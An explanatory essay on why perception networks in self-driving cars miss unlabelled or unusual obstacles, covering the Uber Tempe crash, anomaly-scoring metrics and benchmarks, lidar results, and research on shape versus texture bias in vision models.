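Training teaches the network to treat unlabelled objects as background. The network proposes many boxes, and the training software compares each with the boxes that people drew. In a typical setup, a proposed box counts as background if its IoU with every labelled box is below 0.5. If a photograph contains a ladder that nobody labelled, even a box that fits the ladder perfectly becomes a training example of background. Reporting an object there increases the loss, so the network learns to ignore ladders.

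*Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021) measured the effect by training a standard detector, Mask R-CNN, on photographs in which only 20 categories had labels, then testing it on 60 others. Its average recall on those 60 was 10.9%. Average recall is the share of objects that the detector's best 100 boxes find, averaged over stricter and looser standards of overlap. The detector still found 78.6% of bears, perhaps because the 20 categories included other four-legged animals, but only 1.2% of skis.

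To keep the network from learning that unlabelled objects are background, the researchers cut out the labelled objects and pasted them onto a new background. They made this background by enlarging a small patch of the original photograph, since such a patch rarely contains a whole unlabelled object. They trained the box-finding part of the network on these artificial images and the outlining part on real ones. Average recall rose to 30.8% without any extra labels, so treating unlabelled objects as background had evidently caused much of the failure. Recall for skis, however, reached only 8.1%.

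Detectors sometimes assign an unfamiliar object to a category they were trained on instead of treating it as background. One of the detectors that Dhamija and colleagues tested was trained on 20 categories that didn't include elephants, and it labelled an elephant a cow with a score of 0.96. They also point out that a background category can't cover everything, because the number of possible objects is unlimited and training can include only a few of them.

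### The Uber crash in Tempe

A fixed list of categories can also cause trouble after the sensors and the detector have done their work. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The investigators' report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the software's output moment by moment:

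| Time before impact | Category | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
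| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its category. A vehicle, for example, would normally continue along its lane. Whenever the category changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Two positions are enough to show that something is moving sideways, but after each change the software had only one. It gave objects in the "other" category no goal and treated them as stationary.

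The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road, because its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It might still have predicted her path from her movement if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian.

The car still had enough room to stop 2.6 seconds before impact, when it was about 50 m away. It was travelling at about 44.6 mph and needed about 42 m to stop, given the software's limits on how hard it could brake (7 m/s²) and how quickly it could increase the braking. By the time the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 m remained. The software then delayed braking for another second, which Uber had designed it to do because the company was worried about false alarms.

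The NTSB gives the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and lists Uber's weak safety practices among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its category changes. The crash shows why a tracker shouldn't depend on an object's category staying the same. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* mentions 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, including one in which a car drove into a bollard in a bicycle lane.

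### Scoring how unfamiliar something looks

Some methods skip naming altogether and only ask whether space is occupied. Another approach keeps the categories but adds an anomaly score, a number that estimates how unlike the training categories a pixel or lidar point is. The simplest score uses the largest softmax probability:

$$s_{\text{softmax}} = 1 - \max_k p_k$$

In the five-category example, the ladder and the tarmac both score 0.07, so this score can't tell them apart. The energy score uses the logits themselves:

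$$E = -T \ln \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

The temperature $T$ is a constant, often set to 1. The ladder's energy is then −1.07 and the tarmac's is −6.07. Higher energy suggests a less familiar object, so this score does separate the ladder from the tarmac. However, it relies on unfamiliar objects producing low logits, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

Newer segmentation networks make a third kind of score possible. Instead of classifying each pixel separately, they propose about a hundred masks, each with its own category probabilities. Mask $i$ gives pixel $x$ a value $m_i(x)$ between 0 and 1 for how strongly it covers the pixel, and $c_{ik}$ is the probability that the mask shows category $k$. A pixel can belong to no mask at all, so the score is high wherever every mask rejects it:

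$$s_{\text{mask}}(x) = 1 - \max_i \left[ m_i(x)\, \max_k c_{ik} \right]$$

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) uses a version of the anomaly score that counts only masks with a confident, known category. Suppose the network is 95% sure that a mask shows road. If the mask covers a ladder pixel with a value of only 0.1, and no other mask covers it, the pixel scores about 0.9. But if the road mask spreads over the ladder with a value of 0.98, the score drops to 0.07, and the method misses the ladder again. RbA ("rejected by all") is a widely used score based on the same idea.

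### What false alarms mean for a moving car

To use any of these scores, engineers must choose a threshold above which a pixel's score triggers an alarm. Researchers use three measures to compare the scores.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random anomalous pixel scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50%. Average precision depends on precision and recall:

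$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that raise an alarm. Average precision is the average of the precision over all levels of recall. The third measure, FPR95, is the share of normal pixels that raise a false alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones:

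$$\text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

A small FPR95 can still mean many false alarms, because normal pixels are so common. In the obstacle track of *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), which covers only the road, obstacles fill 0.12% of all pixels and clear road fills 39.08%. In an image of 1920 by 1080 pixels, that is about 2,500 obstacle pixels and 810,000 road pixels. The softmax score had an FPR95 of 16.6% in 2021, which means about 135,000 road pixels wrongly flagged as obstacles in every frame. At 0.07%, a typical result for the best recent methods, about 570 road pixels are wrongly flagged, compared with about 2,360 obstacle pixels correctly flagged.

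Software can remove 570 false pixels if they are scattered, but in groups of 50 they would form about 11 imaginary obstacles in one frame. Even if further filtering left only one imaginary obstacle in every thousand frames, a car that processes ten frames a second would detect one every 100 seconds, or about every 1.3 km at 30 mph. The car could wait until an obstacle appears in several frames in a row before reacting, but an oddly coloured patch of tarmac is likely to look odd in every frame.

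The 95% is also misleading because it is a share of pixels, not objects. The 327 images in the obstacle track contain about 810,000 obstacle pixels, so a method can miss 40,000 of them and still reach 95%. The 30-metre chain in the earlier example covers about 220 pixels, so a method could miss more than 180 such chains completely and still reach 95%.

### Results on photographs

SegmentMeIfYouCan has two tracks. The anomaly track contains 100 photographs from the web, in which 26 kinds of object that don't fit any Cityscapes category, such as animals and unusual vehicles, can appear anywhere in the scene. The obstacle track has 31 kinds of object on the road, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, sometimes at night or in snow. Chan and colleagues keep the correct labels secret and score the predictions other researchers submit, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test.

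The table shows results for the obstacle track, with the later ones from Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*.

| Method | Average precision | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score, 2021 | 15.7% | 16.6% |
| Void classifier, 2021 | 9.2% | 41.5% |
| Maximized entropy, 2021 | 85.1% | 0.8% |
| RbA | 91.8% | 0.5% |
| MultiShiftSeg | 95.29% | 0.07% |
| OoDDINO | 94.5% | 0.05% |
| LARAD | 90.61% | 0.07% |

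The void classifier adds a category for everything else and learns it from unlabelled or ignored regions. It did worse than the plain softmax score, which supports the warning from Dhamija and colleagues about background categories. Maximized entropy instead uses objects from other photographs and trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly across its categories for those objects. They don't need to match the objects in the test, because the training only has to lower the network's confidence on things that are not on its list.

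Chan and colleagues also count whole obstacles, which is closer to what a car needs. For each real obstacle $k$ they calculate

$$\text{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap \hat{K}|}{|(k \cup \hat{K}) \setminus A|}$$

Here $\hat{K}$ contains all predicted regions that touch the obstacle, and $A$ contains the pixels of other real obstacles, so a prediction that covers two neighbouring objects isn't penalized for merging them. The obstacle counts as found if the result is above a threshold. Even at the loosest threshold, 0.25, maximized entropy missed 136 of the 388 obstacles and produced 151 regions that did not match a real obstacle well enough. The softmax score missed 255 and produced 1,494 such regions.

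The best method of 2021 had a false-positive rate below 1% and missed about a third of the obstacles. Pixel scores have improved a great deal since then, but the comparison by Mu and colleagues covers only pixels, so it doesn't show how many whole obstacles the newer methods still miss.

### Results with lidar

Lidar tests are harder, partly because unfamiliar objects return few points. For their benchmark, Nekrasov and colleagues drove a car with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras past objects such as chairs, buckets and surfboards. They staged 68 of the 70 recordings on quiet roads, with a spotter at each end to warn of traffic. The other two show objects they came across during normal driving.

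A typical object in these recordings is less than a metre high and returns fewer than 50 points on average. The scoring covers only objects within 50 m that return at least five points. This is reasonable for comparing networks, but it leaves out the thinnest obstacles, which may return fewer than five.

The main results below are for the validation recordings, as listed in Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *ReinSeg*.

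| Method | AUROC | Average precision | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 73.00% | 1.64% | 100% |
| Largest logit | 87.27% | 2.02% | 68.76% |
| Ensemble | 90.93% | 6.94% | 37.34% |
| Relative energy learning | 97.12% | 10.68% | 11.60% |
| LIDO | 95.05% | 27.54% | 34.85% |
| ReinSeg | 97.24% | 35.67% | 10.61% |

The ensemble uses disagreement between three separately trained networks. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) is an energy-based method that also trains on synthetic unfamiliar objects. LIDO, from Simone Mosco and colleagues (2026), measures how far a point's internal features lie from those of the known categories. ReinSeg adds camera information to LIDO, but limits the resulting change in each point's features to 10% of their size. Without that limit, average precision fell to 18.43% and FPR95 rose to 77.77%.

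A detector with an AUROC of 97% can still raise many false alarms, because unfamiliar objects make up so little of each scan. In these recordings, scans average about 99,000 points, and only 45 of them belong to unfamiliar objects. When set to catch 42 of those 45, ReinSeg raises about 10,500 false alarms per scan and LIDO about 34,500. Only one ReinSeg alarm in 250 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, FPR95 would have to fall to about 0.04%. A planner couldn't stop for every flagged point, but it could check the flagged areas more closely.

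*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) added bad weather and darkness. The dataset has 12,661 frames from 52 scenes, recorded with a 128-beam lidar and six cameras in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night. The unfamiliar objects include ladders, clothes racks, folding chairs, shovels and shopping carts. Training uses only scenes without them, and the researchers recorded the test scenes in different places, so a network can't succeed by memorizing the background.

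| Network and score | AUROC | Average precision | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3Former, softmax | 26.35% | 0.27% | 99.50% |
| P3Former, energy | 37.94% | 0.65% | 99.79% |
| P3Former, RbA | 89.80% | 3.53% | 45.94% |
| Mask4Former-3D, softmax | 79.43% | 10.27% | 98.74% |
| Mask4Former-3D, energy | 70.77% | 10.65% | 98.15% |
| Mask4Former-3D, RbA | 67.91% | 12.57% | 100% |
| LIDO | 91.70% | 4.44% | 32.66% |

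P3Former's softmax score did much worse than guessing, which means the network was usually more confident about unfamiliar objects than about ordinary surroundings. RbA gave the best AUROC of the three scores on P3Former and the worst on Mask4Former-3D, so no score is reliably better than the others. How well each one works depends on what the network has learned. Mask4Former-3D with RbA had the highest average precision but the worst possible FPR95. It probably ranks some unfamiliar objects near the top and others below almost everything else, which would be dangerous in a car.

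Yan and colleagues then set each method's threshold to catch 95% of the anomalous points in the validation scenes, and relabelled every point above it as unfamiliar. With LIDO, the best method, IoU for unfamiliar objects was only 1.07%. Average IoU for the known categories fell from 40.99% to 22.98% because many ordinary points lost their correct labels.

Adding cameras helped networks recognise known categories in familiar kinds of scene, but it didn't consistently help with unfamiliar objects. The benchmark also provides less evidence about bad weather than its design suggests, since 77% of the anomalous points in the test scenes come from clear conditions. All the methods use single frames, so a system that combined several scans might do better.

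### Describing objects in words

Open-vocabulary detectors replace the fixed list with text. A user can type "ladder", and the detector looks for regions whose features match the word. *Detecting Twenty-thousand Classes using Image-level Supervision* (2022) showed how to train one without drawing boxes for every category. If a photograph has only the label "ladder", the training software assigns that label to the largest box the detector proposes. That box may be larger than the ladder, but over many photographs the labels are accurate enough to learn from.

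A longer list makes it more likely that a ladder is on it, but someone or something still has to choose the words. Many of these systems build on CLIP, a network that converts images and text into lists of numbers that it can compare. If $v$ represents a patch of the image and $t_k$ represents a description, the probability of that description is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\cos(v,\,t_k)/T}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(v,\,t_j)/T}}$$

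This is softmax again, now over whatever descriptions the user supplied.

Yan and Elger use CLIP to check possible obstacles. Their software outlines the road, looks for gaps in the road mask, and compares the image patch at each gap with descriptions of the 19 Cityscapes categories. If any category gets a probability above 0.8, the software treats the patch as a known object and sets its anomaly score to 0.05. Otherwise it sets the score to 0.99. The method needs no extra training. It builds on Maskomaly and beat it on most measures.

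Yan and Elger's method could still mistake a chain for a fence and dismiss it. Suppose the patch containing the chain has a similarity of 0.25 to "fence" and 0.20 to each of the other 18 descriptions. With CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, "fence" gets a probability of 89%, and the anomaly score drops to 0.05. Yan and Elger can add general descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road", which gives the patch another possible match. But CLIP checks only the gaps in the road mask, so it won't check a ladder that the segmentation network has labelled as road.

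Other systems use an open-vocabulary detector to find as many objects as possible, then suppress the ordinary ones. OoDDINO works this way and has the lowest FPR95 in the table of results on photographs. According to Mu and colleagues, the chain of large models makes such systems too slow for real-time use in a car with limited computing power. They also argue that vision-language methods are poor at judging whether an object belongs where it is. For example, "traffic cone" is the right label for a cone at the roadside or in the middle of the lane, but only the one in the lane blocks the car.

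### Familiar objects in odd poses and places

An object on the list can cause the same trouble as an unfamiliar one if it appears in an unusual place. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at different positions in a picture of a living room. Although the detector had been trained on elephants, it missed this one completely at some positions and labelled it a chair at another. Adding the elephant also caused the detector to miss a cup and some books that the elephant didn't touch, and to change another object's label from chair to couch.

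Rosenfeld and colleagues repeated the test with other objects across 29 images. By a fairly loose standard, the pasted object disrupted detection of the original objects at 20.6% of positions. Some of these disruptions occurred because the pasted object covered the original ones, but where it covered none of them, the figure was still 4.5%.

Another example suggests that detectors can mislabel an object because they also use features from its surroundings. A detector labelled a partly hidden cat a zebra. The label stayed the same when the researchers blanked out everything outside the cat's box, but it changed to "cat" when they also blanked out the surroundings inside the box. It changed to "dog" when they filled the area outside the box with random noise. Using the surroundings normally helps, especially with small objects, but it can mislead the detector when they are unusual.

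The detectors dated from 2018 and the pasted objects had unnaturally sharp edges, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. John Tsotsos, one of the researchers, suggests in Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* that people cope better because they notice their confusion and look again, while most networks process an image in a single pass. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

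Networks can fail on familiar objects in unusual poses as well as unusual places. For example, a lamp post may lie across a road, but photographs almost always show lamp posts upright. Michael Alcorn and colleagues (2019) rotated 3D models of everyday objects that a well-known network recognised in their usual poses, and found that it misclassified them in about 97% of possible poses. *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (2021) likewise describes networks, unlike people, as sensitive to rotation and other changes of position. People can also design objects to exploit these weaknesses.

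Mu and colleagues train a network on images of misplaced objects. Most training methods paste in objects from other photographs, which the network may learn to spot by their unusual texture. LARAD instead moves objects from the background of a street photograph onto the road in the same picture, so the lighting and texture still match and only the position is wrong. They removed implausible results, such as floating objects, by hand and kept more than 6,000 images.

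LARAD did well on SegmentMeIfYouCan, but on a test with many tiny obstacles its average precision was 77.81%, compared with 93.55% for another method, PixOOD. Mu and colleagues attribute the lower score to LARAD's reliance on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated objects, which could include a short bollard seen from far away.

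## Shape, texture and what the robustness studies explain

One popular explanation that would cover many of these failures is that networks recognise things mainly by surface texture, while people go by shape. A chain has very little surface, so a network that depends on texture could easily overlook it. The idea comes from experiments in which people and networks named objects in pictures, and later studies have revised it a good deal.

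### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which shape and texture conflict. They started with 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. They also collected 48 photographs of textures, three per category. The animal textures showed skin or fur, and the textures for man-made objects showed many copies side by side, such as rows of bottles. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study named correctly.

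The researchers then used a technique called style transfer to change the objects' textures while keeping their contours. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of shape and texture categories, for a total of 1,280 cue-conflict images. They left 80 of these out of the analysis because the shape and texture came from the same category.

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern to limit further processing in the brain, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The networks chose from the same 16 categories. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that match either cue:

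$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a convolutional network (one that slides small learned filters across the image), scored 22.1%, and the other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. For a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 ranked the label "Indian elephant" first. Another group of people often named the shapes even though the researchers had asked them to ignore the shapes and name the textures.

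All four networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in which texture alone is often enough to identify the object. Geirhos and colleagues re-rendered each photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images had a shape bias of 81%, so the preference for texture depends heavily on the training data.

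The researchers also built object detectors on top of these networks, a test a little closer to driving. On a standard set of everyday photographs, the detectors scored 70.7 out of 100 with ordinary training, 74.0 with a mixture of ordinary and stylised images, and 75.1 when that mixture was followed by a further round on ordinary images. Geirhos and colleagues credit shape for the gain, since the boxes a detector draws follow an object's outline. But the network trained only on stylised images scored 70.6, despite a much higher shape bias than the ordinary one, so more variety in the training images seems a better explanation.

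### Problems with the test

Style transfer adds texture to the white background as well as to the object, so a typical cue-conflict image contains far more texture than shape. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50's preference for texture fell linearly as that background was faded to white. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) likewise reports that shape bias rose in every model as the background texture became fainter. The human scores may also be skewed towards shape, because the icons that people clicked on showed outlines of the objects.

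Even people struggle with many of the images. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to name the shape in some images and the texture in others, then measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. When convolutional networks could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet categories instead of 16, they named the shape correctly 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time, so most of their answers matched neither.

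The shape-bias formula discards answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that gets 80% and 20% right, although the first gets neither right on 90% of the images. When Kim and colleagues stored the weights of several networks with fewer and fewer bits, the networks became less accurate at ordinary recognition, yet their shape bias on the cue-conflict images went up.

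Kim and colleagues therefore score the two cues separately, on 6,000 new images that each contain only one of them. If the correct category is in position $r_i$ in the network's ranking of all the categories for image $i$, its sensitivity to that cue is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A correct answer ranked second earns half a point, and one ranked hundredth earns a hundredth of a point. By this measure, sensitivity to both shape and texture fell as the researchers stored the weights with fewer bits. The standard ResNet-50 had almost no preference, with texture making up 0.49 of its total sensitivity, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. This result calls for some caution, because the shape images come from ten categories, including clocks and hourglasses, and the texture images from ten others, including strawberries and brain coral. If one set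 of categories is harder to recognize, that would look like a preference for one cue.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, avoided the conflict by weakening one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs. To disrupt global shape (the overall outline and arrangement), they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares. A 6 by 6 grid also disrupted local shape, the contours of an object's parts. A smoothing filter that preserves edges removed much of the texture, and converting the pictures to grey removed the colour. Twenty people and a range of networks then named the objects, with people this time choosing from written names instead of icons. The table shows how much of their accuracy on the original photographs the people and networks kept.

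| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy when the squares of an image were shuffled. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each square intact, so a network that recognised objects by texture should have lost little. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. Modern training, with more varied images and longer schedules, removes much of the difference between networks and people, and CLIP, which was trained on images together with text, comes very close to people.

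The same table also supports a weaker version of the original claim, that the standard ResNet-50 depends on texture more than people do. Reducing texture lowered its accuracy by a fifth and people's by only about 2%. The exact figures for local shape are less certain because shuffling creates false edges where the squares meet, which may lower a network's accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape. Burgert and colleagues also point out that modern training often includes similar distortions, so those networks may tolerate them only because of that training.

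### Pictures made from the same pieces

Up close, a chain's local shape is a row of links. From further away, it is a series of short dark edges, much like a crack or a strip of tar. The chain's global shape, the long curve from one post to the other, marks it as a barrier. A network could therefore be good at recognizing shape in general but bad at recognizing global shape.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, devised a test of global shape alone. They used an image generator to paint pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces. In one arrangement the pieces show a wolf, for example, and in another an elephant. Both pictures contain exactly the same local detail, so a network can tell them apart only by how the pieces fit together. It gets credit for a pair only if it names both pictures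 correctly:

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{both pictures in pair } i \text{ correct}\right]$$

CSS stands for configural shape score. With nine categories, random guesses would score $1/81$, or about 1.2%. The researchers tested 86 trained models:

| Model | CSS |
|---|---|
| BagNets, which use only small patches of the image | 1.4% to 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.67% |
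| ViT-B/16, trained on category labels | 23.61% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 61.11% |
| SigLIP, trained on images with text | 77.78% |

The last three are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let each patch exchange information with all the others. This design alone doesn't produce a high score, because ViT-B/16 and SigLIP differ by 54 points here despite having almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. Small differences in the table mean little. The scores are all consistent with a test of 72 pairs, and if that was the test size, ViT-B/16 beat ResNet-50 by only five pairs.

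To see how DINOv2 does this, Doshi and colleagues also restricted which patches in its middle layers could exchange information. The score dropped sharply when patches could exchange information only with neighbours one or two steps away, but hardly changed when they were limited to more distant patches. Recognising a chain from scattered glints seems to require the same kind of long-range connection, although the anagram test does not directly measure chain recognition.

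Training on stylised images had greatly raised shape bias, but it made little or no difference to CSS. Across all the models, shape bias accounted for only about 41% of the variation in CSS. A network with a high shape bias may therefore have learned to ignore texture without getting much better at putting an object's parts together.

### Training on an infant's view

Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast and nearly colourless world. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, asked whether this poor start helps people learn to rely on shape. They trained networks on images that gradually sharpened and gained contrast and colour, following measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. Their formula for the width of the blur, in pixels, simplifies to

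$$\sigma = \frac{w}{750\,x}$$

where $w$ is the width of the image and $x$ is visual acuity, with 1 for normal adult sight (20/20). To imitate poor contrast sensitivity, the software split each image into patterns of different fineness and deleted the faintest ones, fewer of them as the simulated child grew older.

With ordinary training on 1.5 million images, a ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 62.99%. The strongest version of the new training raised its shape bias to 0.90, about the level of a four-year-old. A balanced version raised shape bias to 0.83 but lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, while a gentler one raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.03%. Showing the network the same mixture of clear and degraded images in random order produced less shape bias.

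Contrast mattered more than blur, which had been the focus of earlier research. In a smaller experiment, contrast development alone raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.73, while blur alone raised it to 0.41.

Lu and colleagues then used a harder test, IllusionBench, whose 6,874 pictures show ordinary scenes arranged to form a larger shape. Buildings and trees might together outline an animal, for example. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.71% of the pictures, a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images in 14.32%, and the strongest infant-style version in 36.21%. This is good evidence that the new training improves recognition of global shape, and not only the score on cue-conflict images.

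This training might still make a network worse at noticing chains. At an acuity of 20/600, roughly a newborn's, the formula gives a blur of about 9 pixels for an image 224 pixels wide. A line one pixel thick then keeps only about 4% of its contrast, and the contrast step may delete what remains. The network would therefore start learning about thin objects late. It is unclear whether it would catch up, because Lu and colleagues tested such networks on whole objects, faces and large hidden shapes.

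### The largest models and their mistakes

On the original cue-conflict images, the largest models now come close to people in preferring shape over texture. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues (2023) reported a shape bias of 87% for a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Robert Geirhos (2023) turned the image generator Imagen into a classifier and measured 99%, which is higher than people score. Lu and colleagues' result is lower than Imagen's, although they call it the strongest shape bias reported to date.

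*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) extended the test to vision-language models, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision. These models tend to be more shape-biased than the image networks inside them, according to a summary in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues, 2025). The wording of the prompt can also shift the balance between shape and texture, as *TextureSAM* (2025) notes. If the prompt alone can change a model's shape bias, the test must partly measure how the model selects an answer, not only what it can detect.

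Large models did much worse at finding hidden shapes. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash named 21.24% of them, GPT-4o 15.17% and Llama 4 Scout 12.47%, even when prompted to look for a shape. All three models are old, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones. But they show that a large general-purpose model can describe a scene fluently and still miss a shape that spans the whole picture.

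A network could match people's accuracy and even their shape bias while failing on completely different images. Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann (2020) proposed a measure for this, called error consistency. If two observers are right on shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the images, and their errors are unrelated, they should both be right or both be wrong on a share

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

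Error consistency compares the agreement actually observed, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with this baseline:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

For example, a person and a network that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of images by chance. If they agree on 80%, then $\kappa$ is 0.375.

One study found that different convolutional networks made very similar mistakes to each other, but that their agreement with people was little better than chance. A larger study by Geirhos and colleagues (2021) found that the best models matched people's accuracy on most kinds of distorted image but still made different errors. The difference appeared to shrink in models trained on far more data. A driving network with a high average score can therefore still fail where a person wouldn't. For example, it might handle fog better than a human driver but miss a chain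 in full daylight.

### Does more shape bias make networks more robust?

The best-known test of robustness is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, such as noise, blur, snow and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. For each kind of corruption $c$, it adds up a network's error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the severities $s$ and divides by those of AlexNet, an older network:

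$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_s E_{s,c}}{\sum_s E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The final score is the average over all 15 kinds of corruption, as a percentage, and lower is better. Geirhos and colleagues reported 76.7 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 69.3 for one trained on both ordinary and stylised images. They took this as a benefit of relying on shape. But the version trained only on stylised images scored 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network. Their detection results show the same pattern. The stylised-only version did better than the ordinary network on noise and much worse on some kinds of blur.

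Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tested whether shape bias causes robustness. They trained some networks on edge maps, which are line drawings of the photographs without texture, before a second round that included ordinary photographs. Of 400 cue-conflict images, the ordinary network classified 63 by shape, the one trained on stylised images 144 and the one trained on edge maps 155. If shape bias caused robustness, the edge-map network should have been the most robust, but only the stylised images helped considerably against corruption. Blending ordinary photographs with stylised edge maps gave the best robustness, even though this strongly reduced shape bias.

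They conclude that training on stylised images helps because it adds variety, and that shape bias is a by-product. Consistent with this, they found that retraining only a small set of scaling values inside an ordinary network raised its shape bias considerably. The network had apparently already learned to detect shapes but gave them little weight.

Shape bias and robustness can still correlate strongly. Among the 43 image classifiers that Heinert and colleagues tested, the ranking by cue-conflict shape bias correlated with the ranking by robustness at 0.79. A network's average performance when either shape or texture cues were missing was a better predictor, at 0.95. Doshi and colleagues found that CSS correlated with robustness to noise at 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. So having several cues to fall back on, including global shape, seems more useful to a network than preferring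 shape over texture. But these studies compared finished models that differ in many ways, so the correlations can't establish causation.

The infant-style training doesn't settle the question either. It doubled accuracy under severe noise, blur and bad weather, but a network trained on blurred images might handle blur better whatever cue it relies on.

Corruption tests also cover only one way the world can differ from the training data. Rohan Taori and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to artificial corruptions often didn't carry over to natural changes, such as new photographs from a different source. A chain across an entrance is a natural change, since the image is sharp and well lit and only the chain is unusual.

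### From naming an object to noticing it

Most of these experiments test how networks identify a single large object in the middle of a picture, whereas a car has to detect that something is there at all. No study described so far measures how often a network misses a chain or a pole because it relies on texture or local shape, so the link to real collisions is an inference that depends on several assumptions.

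A model can use the example chain's shape only if the chain covers enough pixels. At 30 m it may not, so poor resolution alone could explain a miss. At the short range that mattered in the Dallas collision, reliance on the wrong cue is a more plausible explanation.

The networks in the car must also depend on texture or local shape as heavily as the standard ResNet-50 does. Modern training greatly reduces that dependence, and the companies don't publish comparable measurements for their own networks.

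A more basic problem is that a misleading cue explains a missed chain only if it makes the model label the chain "road" or "background" rather than another object. The cue-conflict test can't show whether this happens, because every answer it allows is an object. Texture could cause this error, since tarmac fills most of any image patch that contains a distant chain. Local shape could too, since a short stretch of chain looks like a crack. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has direct evidence.

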